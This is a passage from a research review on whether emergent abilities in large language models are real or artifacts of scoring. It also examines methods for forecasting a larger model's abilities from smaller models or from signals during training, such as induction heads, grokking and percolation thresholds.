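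Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because each example comes with the specific model he asked for. The predictions come from the variables and the rule that connects them, and "emergent" is only a label for systems that have both. Calling reasoning in large language models emergent still predicts nothing until someone identifies the variables.

Wolpert and Krakauer (2026), in *The Logic of Emergence*, have tried to give the label a more general basis. They observe that sciences at different scales seem to need different mathematical languages. To compare these languages, they extend model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal statements relate to the structures that make them true. Their framework brings together coarse-graining, broken symmetry and other earlier accounts, and they apply it to how genetics emerges from chemistry and psychology from neurobiology. They find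 more than one way to rank the sciences from lower to higher. If the relation between sciences can run in loops, all of them might even have to collapse into one. Even with this framework, a forecaster would still need to find the right variables for each system.

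## Were the sudden jumps in language models real?

Most of the evidence for sudden jumps comes from graphs that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 from tests of five families of language models. Most of these tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question.

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest sizes (billions of parameters) | An ability, and the size at which it appeared |
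|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 6.7, 13, 175 | Three-digit addition and subtraction, 13 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 29, 68, 137 | A similar arithmetic test, 68 |
| Gopher | 4 | 1.4, 7.1, 280 | Truthful answers to trick questions, 280 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 1.4, 7.1, 70 | Exam questions in 30 subjects, 70 |
| PaLM | 3 | 8, 62, 540 | Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences, 540 |

The curves have very few data points in the range where scores rise. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and its accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% between those sizes. Gopher's largest version was 39 times the size of the next largest. Across such a gap, a steady rise would look the same on the graph as a jump at a single size.

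Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. By their count, scores jumped on 67 tasks and improved smoothly on 58. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Two of the researchers did the sorting by hand, and they acknowledged that deciding which scores count as near chance is partly a matter of judgement. For 42 of the 67 tasks, the jump appeared only with PaLM, which came in just three sizes.

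Performance that stayed flat as models grew could mislead people too. GPT-3's largest version did no better than chance at comparing a word's meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the cause was its design, in which the model reads text in only one direction. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and eight times GPT-3's training compute. But size wasn't all that mattered. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, although both were bigger models.

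### Ten correct symbols in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten symbols, this gives:

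| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p, the chance of getting each symbol in a ten-symbol answer right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected number of wrong symbols falls by two, but the exact-match score barely rises. The score rises by 55 points when p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the expected number of wrong symbols falls by less than one. A model's loss is closely tied to p, so a smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in accuracy.

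Small tests make improvement look more sudden than it is. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a 100-question test, the same as a model with no ability at all.

GPT-3's three-digit sums fit this account fairly well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last gain is still the biggest, but it came with a thirteenfold increase in model size, compared with roughly a doubling for the first. Digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters and by about 13 points per doubling after that, so progress did not speed up.

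### Making jumps vanish and appear

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four versions of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact scoring produced jumps when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of symbols one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Under this measure the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer at about the rate the formula predicts.

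Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is only one edit away from the right answer but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer's group plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Both points are correct, but neither undermines the main argument. Schaeffer's formula predicts a large rise in accuracy and explains it without any sudden change inside the model.

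The second test covered BIG-Bench as a whole. Contributors had scored its tasks with 39 preferred measures, and at most five of these showed any jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei's team had labelled by hand appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two measures, because most jumps would appear under the most common measures anyway. The other 8% appeared under other measures, which may also distort the results, although some later papers treat these jumps as having survived the criticism.

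The automatic test for jumps was also strict. It divided the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next, and Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group required a result above 100. A family of four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned about chance findings. With about 220 tasks, 40 measures and ten model families, there are up to 88,000 combinations to search, and a few will show a jump by luck.

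In the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose performance improved smoothly with size, then changed the scoring. One type of network compressed photographs and rebuilt them. Its average error fell steadily as the networks got larger, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply at a certain size. Another type classified handwritten characters, and it seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when it scored only for getting several in a row right. These experiments show that the choice of measure can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

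The paper concludes only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and adds that large language models may still have emergent ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

### When only a perfect answer will do

People often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. For such uses, exact match is the appropriate measure, and the model's usefulness really rises steeply even though its underlying skill improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

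Even small error rates still show up in long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested language models on adding pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 questions at each length. Accuracy fell markedly as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. By the formula above, a model that gets 99% of digits right would be correct on about 82% of 20-digit answers and 37% of 100-digit ones. Real errors are less random than the formula assumes, and *AI-rithmetic* finds recognizable causes for most of them.

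### Thresholds under smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these measures, such as the BLEU score for translations, also change sharply when a model's error rate changes slightly. Berti and colleagues still cite four tasks that show jumps under partial credit. Wei and colleagues list one of the four, a test on the chemical elements, among the tasks that improve smoothly, which suggests that researchers have used the category of emergence loosely.

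Wei and colleagues also pointed out that many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, so errors can't compound. Schaeffer attributes these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but a tiny shift in those probabilities would earn it full credit. The average over a whole test would jump only if many questions flipped from wrong to right at about the same model size.

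Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, collected much denser data. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against the model's loss instead of its size. On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell along the same curve.

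Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers repeated the analysis for the exam questions using a continuous measure, the probability the model gave the correct option, and still found a threshold.

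Du and colleagues also criticized one of Schaeffer's tests. Schaeffer's group had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5 if A is correct a quarter of the time, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A family of models that moved gradually from the first pattern to the second would improve smoothly without learning any answers. Du and colleagues suspect that this happened with LaMDA, and that only its largest version beat the score for uniform guessing. They had to infer how Schaeffer's group had scaled the scores, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

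The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are more like bends in a curve than jumps, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. That value is specific to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level. Loss is also an incomplete guide to performance. Berti and colleagues cite work in which two models had the same loss but performed very differently on later tasks, because the tasks differed from the training text.

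### Luck between training runs

Wei's graphs generally have one training run for each model size. Two runs of the same design can give different results, because training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to find out how much this matters (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026).

In the main task, the team trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the networks wrote the answer backwards, and markers showed each digit's position. The team trained 200 networks at each size, which differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples.

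At many sizes the results split into two groups, with some networks handling the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely. As size increased, the share of networks with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those networks. But the most common result jumped from failure to success.

The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily across five model sizes.

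| Size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who had only the last column would report that the ability appears suddenly at size 4, and one with different luck might report size 2. Each network either succeeds or fails, so the jump isn't an artifact of the scoring. But there is no threshold size above which networks succeed and below which they fail.

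The groups stayed distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any symbol in the answer. They also found one change that was abrupt for the whole population. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some with three layers did. This looks like a true minimum capacity, although networks had to be larger still before most of them succeeded.

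Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the team approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They erased the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter version, then retrained it on different mixtures of news and exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. A version three times as large was already reliable with 10% exam questions.

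This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. The questions had four options, so a model would get about 25% by guessing. The runs near zero had failed to give valid answers. Much of the split was therefore between models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question and models that hadn't. Only the models that scored well above 25% had recovered much knowledge.

Averages can also change suddenly. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. A network that follows English grammar turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Average accuracy on such sentences jumped from near zero to about 80% when a tenth of certain training sentences had the more informative structure. Individual runs again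 split, with some scoring near zero and others between 80% and 100%.

### Learning from the prompt

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) proposed that many apparently separate abilities are one ability, in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. If larger models are better at this, their scores will rise on any task for which the tester supplies examples, and a list of 137 emergent abilities may mostly count the same skill many times.

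According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) with no examples in the prompt. The models scored little better than chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorize, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu's team concluded that the other abilities require in-context learning, and that instruction tuning, or further training on following instructions, improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

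In-context learning probably accounts for many of the jumps in Wei and colleagues' graphs, since most of them came from few-shot tests. But examples also show a model what form the answer should take, so a model that fails without them may have the skill but answer in the wrong form. This explanation also leaves open why in-context learning improves with model size and whether it improves suddenly.

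The study's broader conclusion has held up badly. TU Darmstadt said in *LLMs* (2024), a press release about the study, that the evidence did not support the emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats. The models tested were already old by then, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the study's findings apply to later reasoning models, which solve hard problems from a plain request.

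### Which jumps hold up

The jumps in exact-answer arithmetic are largely artefacts of measurement. Scoring the same answers differently removes them, and longer tests reveal some ability in models that had seemed to have none. The rise in correct answers was real and useful, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change in how the models worked.

Memorized facts are a better candidate for a true jump. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and others mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training text, the models memorized almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on unseen text, which has no cut-off that could create them. The minimum of three layers for long addition is also hard to explain as an effect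 of scoring.

Researchers still disagree about the jumps on exam-style benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier researchers, attribute them mainly to models learning the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues think difficulty matters more, because one of their reading tests had much the same format and improved from the start. Sun and Wang found no jumps on any of 12 benchmarks across thousands of open models. But their curves pool many model families with different training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the combined curve could still be smooth.

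The two-outcome account is well supported for small networks, but nobody knows how much it explains in the largest models. Testing it directly would mean training the same large model dozens of times, and even one run is very expensive. Without repeated runs, researchers can't tell whether a jump between two large models comes from the increase in size or from luck in training.

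## Can a larger model's abilities be forecast from smaller models?

Wei and colleagues thought nobody could extrapolate emergent abilities from smaller models. Developers still had good reasons to try, because large training runs are expensive and a dangerous ability is easier to prepare for if they know it is coming. They usually forecast the larger model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into a test score.

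### From compute to loss to score

For the loss, researchers fit a curve such as

L = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. Suppose that c is 1, and that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above it. Suppose also that scores on a four-option test follow an S-shaped curve as the loss falls.

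| Training compute | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.60 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.28 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 77% |

A developer who has trained only the three smallest models can extend the loss column fairly easily. The scores are harder to extend, because they have barely moved from the 25% expected from guessing, and many different S-curves would fit them. Even with the right curve, a small error in the loss leads to a larger error in the forecast score where the curve is steep. At a compute of 1,000, an error of 0.05 in the loss would move the forecast score from 42% to either 36% or 49%.

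Forecasting loss also has problems. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. Models this small are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The team found no reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one with 256. Even so, separate estimates from 128 runs each agreed well near the data but diverged when extrapolated further, mainly because c is so hard to estimate.

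The conversion from loss to score works best when the training data stay the same, as they did for Du and colleagues' three models. *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability, so a developer who improves the data before the larger training run can't rely on the old conversion.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The prediction was very close.

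OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Here it skipped the loss and extrapolated the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts −log(pass rate) by 30%. The pass rate then rises to 4%, 10% and 21% over the next three tenfold increases. These gains all follow the same steady trend, even though the score seems to rise suddenly.

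OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, which is rare in this field. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only if every small model solves each problem at least occasionally, so the forecast didn't test the kind of ability that Wei and colleagues had in mind.

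The same report describes a trend that would have misled forecasters. Larger models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI cited the task as a sign that some abilities remain hard to predict. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the prompt's examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but the test question breaks this pattern. For instance, a woman takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and she wins. She was wrong to take it, but a model that follows the pattern in the examples will answer that she was right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the task to illustrate inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse.

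*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the full two-step method to forecast the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first related training compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answer, using models trained with up to 10²² operations. It then converted probabilities into scores, using both these small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had far more training compute, so the forecast did not rest on small models alone. The largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as many operations as the largest of the small models, and its score was only slightly higher than forecast. Meta published the forecast together with the result, and only for this benchmark.

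### How many tasks follow a clean trend?

A few published successes can't show how often such forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

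Seemingly minor choices also altered the trends. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on a shared sample. Models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner on a question-answering test than models trained on another collection, C4, when the sample was web text, but the order reversed when it was computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered more answer options.

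The 39% figure describes how well a curve fits existing scores, not the share of forecasts that came true, and it might differ for other models and tasks. Some tasks may also show no trend because there is too little data. For example, scores on a yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but the trend was clearer in a study with a wider range of losses.

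Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of each step. They predicted scores directly from compute, with nearly the same formula that OpenAI had used for coding. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the formula, the average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

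These findings conflict less than they seem to. For this test, Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. They showed that an ability already visible in small models can be extrapolated a fairly short way under stable conditions, while Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that those conditions easily fail.

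### The trouble with wrong answers

To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, researchers also have to forecast the probabilities it gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it gives each of the other three options 20%, but wrongly if it gives one of them 50%.

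The team measured this effect in five model families. On about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training compute. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other listed options, and fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not solve the problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

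They argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them competes with the right answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. But those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether they can be forecast.

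Meta's forecast for Llama 3 used the same benchmark, so the problem doesn't always prevent a useful forecast. A curve fitted to whole-test scores can work even if results on many individual questions are erratic. But Meta used Llama 2 to help fit that curve, and a developer whose best models still score at chance has no comparable model to use.

### Forecasting from models that fail

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got information from models that score at chance on a task by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of that task.

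With ordinary prompts, scores began to climb only below a certain loss, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. After fine-tuning, the climb began at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. The researchers described this with

E = k(log D)^α + m

where E is the loss at which scores start to climb, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and m are fitted constants. They measured E for several values of D, then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

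They fitted the law to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of its training, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Task | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|
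| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense questions | 1.9 times ahead |

Counting a forecast with an error of 0.1 as a success is generous, because in the team's calculations for Llama 2, a difference of 0.15 separates the model with 70 billion parameters from one more than four times as large. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed even though an earlier one, based on weaker models, had succeeded. The method is designed to predict where improvement begins, not how high the score will go.

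The largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues also predicted that scores on it would begin to climb at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because that would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

A method from November 2026 uses hints instead of fine-tuning. In their experiments, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution to each problem. On GSM8K, most of their small models scored near zero without help, but with half the words of the solution visible nearly all of them scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with both the size of the hint, H, and the amount of training compute. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the sum

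β₁ log C + β₂H

so that a larger hint has the same effect as a certain amount of extra compute. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original test.

The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. The hints for this forecast came from a second model, which could see the solution and influenced each word of the answer. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it used models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families on GSM8K and two much harder tests, the researchers' median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard laws.

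That is a thousandfold lead, compared with about fourfold from fine-tuning on the same benchmark. It shows that smaller models can provide useful information about larger ones even when the smaller models score near zero. But the large models already existed, so the researchers could check several kinds of hint against known results. They also needed worked solutions, which a safety team may not have for a dangerous task that nobody has yet carried out.

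*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each word of an expert's worked solution, without asking the model to solve anything. A ranking of 18 models based on these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking on hard reasoning tests, compared with only 0.36 for a ranking based on their loss on general web text.

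### Replacing the formula with a neural network

If no single formula fits every task, a neural network might learn the different patterns from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a network on 144 runs, each with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. The average error for a fitted S-curve was 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the new run's true future losses.

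The network also made good forecasts for models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned only from models with 1 billion or fewer. It did well on 13 tasks excluded from its training. About 90% of its advantage over the S-curve came from learning directly from the history of scores, and the rest came from a model's losses on individual words.

These forecasts help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they can't replace a forecast made before the run begins. The network needs data from the first fifth of the large model's training, so it can forecast to at most five times the compute already used. The tests covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers. The simplest baseline in the comparison was a task's average score in past runs. A baseline that assumes the score will stay at its latest value would be harder to beat, especially on tasks where models hardly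 improve.

### Reinforcement learning and tools

Most of these methods forecast what a model learns from predicting text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses another S-shaped curve to relate a model's success to the compute spent on this stage. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), a curve fitted to the early part closely matched the final result.

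The curve's ceiling is difficult to forecast because different training methods level off at different scores. For example, two methods might both score about 5% after one unit of compute and 10% after two, then 17% and 18% after four. Curves that fit these scores can level off at 60% and 90%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers can't reliably identify the ceiling without very long runs. It also finds that the loss from the earlier text-prediction stage strongly predicts the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so the older forecasts remain useful.

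Long-range tests are still scarce. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checks each of its laws separately at ten times the compute used to fit them. A full check at 100 times would have required too much compute, so the researchers trained one large model with the recommended settings and compared its performance with the forecast.

Tools make forecasting harder because they can change what a system can do without any change in its training. In the tests of 100-digit addition, the only model whose accuracy held up could run code, and no curve based on training compute would have predicted that.

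Errors can also compound when AI agents use tools over many steps, as they do in long sums. If all 50 steps of a task must succeed, raising the reliability of each from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 61%. Agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, so real tasks don't follow this calculation exactly, but a small error in forecasting one skill can still lead to a large error in forecasting the whole task. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will reveal less about agents, which must combine many skills. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with long agent tasks, but their experiments covered only mathematics and exam questions.

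### How far ahead?

Wei and colleagues' claim still holds for the method they had in mind, extending a line of test scores. When those scores are all near chance, they provide almost no information for a forecast, and the standard law missed by 12 points on GSM8K even using models with as much as a tenth of the target's compute. The claim fails when researchers measure something more informative than the score.

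If small models sometimes solve a task, and the data and training method stay the same, their results can be used to forecast the performance of a model trained with about a thousand times the compute. OpenAI made such a forecast before it knew the result. If small models never solve the task, forecasts based on fine-tuning reach only two to four times the compute, which is too little for a developer whose next model will use ten times as much. Hints have extended that range to a thousandfold on one mathematics benchmark, but only in hindsight. No method has yet shown a comparable range for agents that use tools, tasks without worked solutions, or trends that may reverse, as the trend on Hindsight Neglect did.

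## Can the moment a network learns a skill be predicted during training?

Developers who can't forecast a skill from smaller models may still get a warning while the large model is training. Researchers have looked for such warnings mainly by studying two sudden changes within a single training run. Both occur in networks small enough to train many times.

### Induction heads and grokking

An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story has mentioned "Captain Brandt" once, and the text has just reached "Captain" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head has labelled each token with the one before it, so "Brandt" carries the label "came after Captain". In a later layer, an induction head matches the current token to that label and makes "Brandt" more likely as the next token. Together the two heads can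 copy any sequence, even one that never appeared in the training text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 1–2% of the way through training for the largest models. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The models also became worse at some predictions, such as the name of a second captain when it differed from the first captain's.

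In small models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong. When the researchers removed these heads from models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, in some cases from just 15 snapshots of training.

The other change is grokking, the long-delayed generalization that Steinhardt counted among machine learning's qualitative changes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found it in small networks that learned tasks such as addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 plus 50 is 13. A network may start to get new sums right only long after it has memorized its training sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that such a network learns and found that it develops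 gradually while the score on new sums stays flat. Forecasters can therefore measure the method's development before the score rises.

### A date from two settings

Two settings that developers choose before training largely determine when induction heads form, according to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the number of updates needed is about

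U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The formula's estimates of when the skill would appear had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times. However, the runs had already finished, and they varied so widely that even sizeable errors would hardly lower the correlation.

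The formula also depends on the kind of text. It implies that doubling the length of the passages cuts the number of updates needed by about a third. But in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived that, for a simplified task, the time needed grows with the square of the passage length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with earlier work. Longer passages make the earlier match harder to find, but in ordinary text they also provide more tokens and more repetition per update.

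### When scattered links join up

Complexity science has produced a quantitative prediction of its own, based on percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into one large cluster. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties that could describe them. They divided both evenly into ten classes. Any property could describe any entity in its class, but the training text paired each entity with only 15% of the properties in that class. To do well, a model had to work out which of the other pairs were also valid.

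Suppose the model has read that bakers are tired, that sailors are tired and that sailors are brave. These facts form a chain from "baker" to "brave", although the two words have never appeared together. Lubana and colleagues proposed that the model starts to generalize when such chains connect a large share of a class.

To find that point, suppose a class has E entities and K properties, and the model has learned each possible link with probability p. A typical entity links to pK properties, and each of those links to about pE other entities. One entity therefore leads to p²EK others. If this number is below 1, the chains soon die out, as aftershocks do when each earthquake triggers fewer than one more. If it is above 1, they keep growing until they join much of the class together. The threshold is therefore

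p = 1/√(EK)

and since there are EK possible links, the model reaches it after learning about √(EK) of them.

Each class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible links and a threshold of about 402 links, or 0.25% of them. At that threshold, an average entity has 4.5 known properties and an average property has 0.22 known entities, and the product of these two numbers is 1. The ten classes together need about 4,025 links, which is also the square root of 900 × 18,000.

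If training adds links at a steady rate, the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √(EK). Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a 2.6-fold increase that should delay the transition by a factor of 1.6. When they divided training time by the square root of the number of properties, the transitions in the models' ability to match properties to entities lined up. As expected, the models learned grammar at about the same time regardless of the number of properties.

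This is better evidence than most of the power laws earlier in this report, because the exponent of one half came from the theory rather than from a fit to data. By the rule set out at the start, it also counts as complexity science's own result, since the derivation uses network scientists' work on random graphs. But Lubana and colleagues developed the theory to explain a delay they had already seen, and they judged the match by eye. Over a 2.6-fold range, an exponent of 0.4 would predict that the delay grows 1.5 times, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.6 times predicted by an exponent of one half.

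The theory predicts how the timing of the transition shifts, but not when the transition happens. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which linked an entity to a property. At that rate, 4,025 different links would appear within about 130 steps, yet the transition came at around step 10,000. Perhaps a model needs several exposures to each link, as Lubana and colleagues assume in a separate calculation. But then it would not learn links at a steady rate, and the square-root rule would no longer follow directly.

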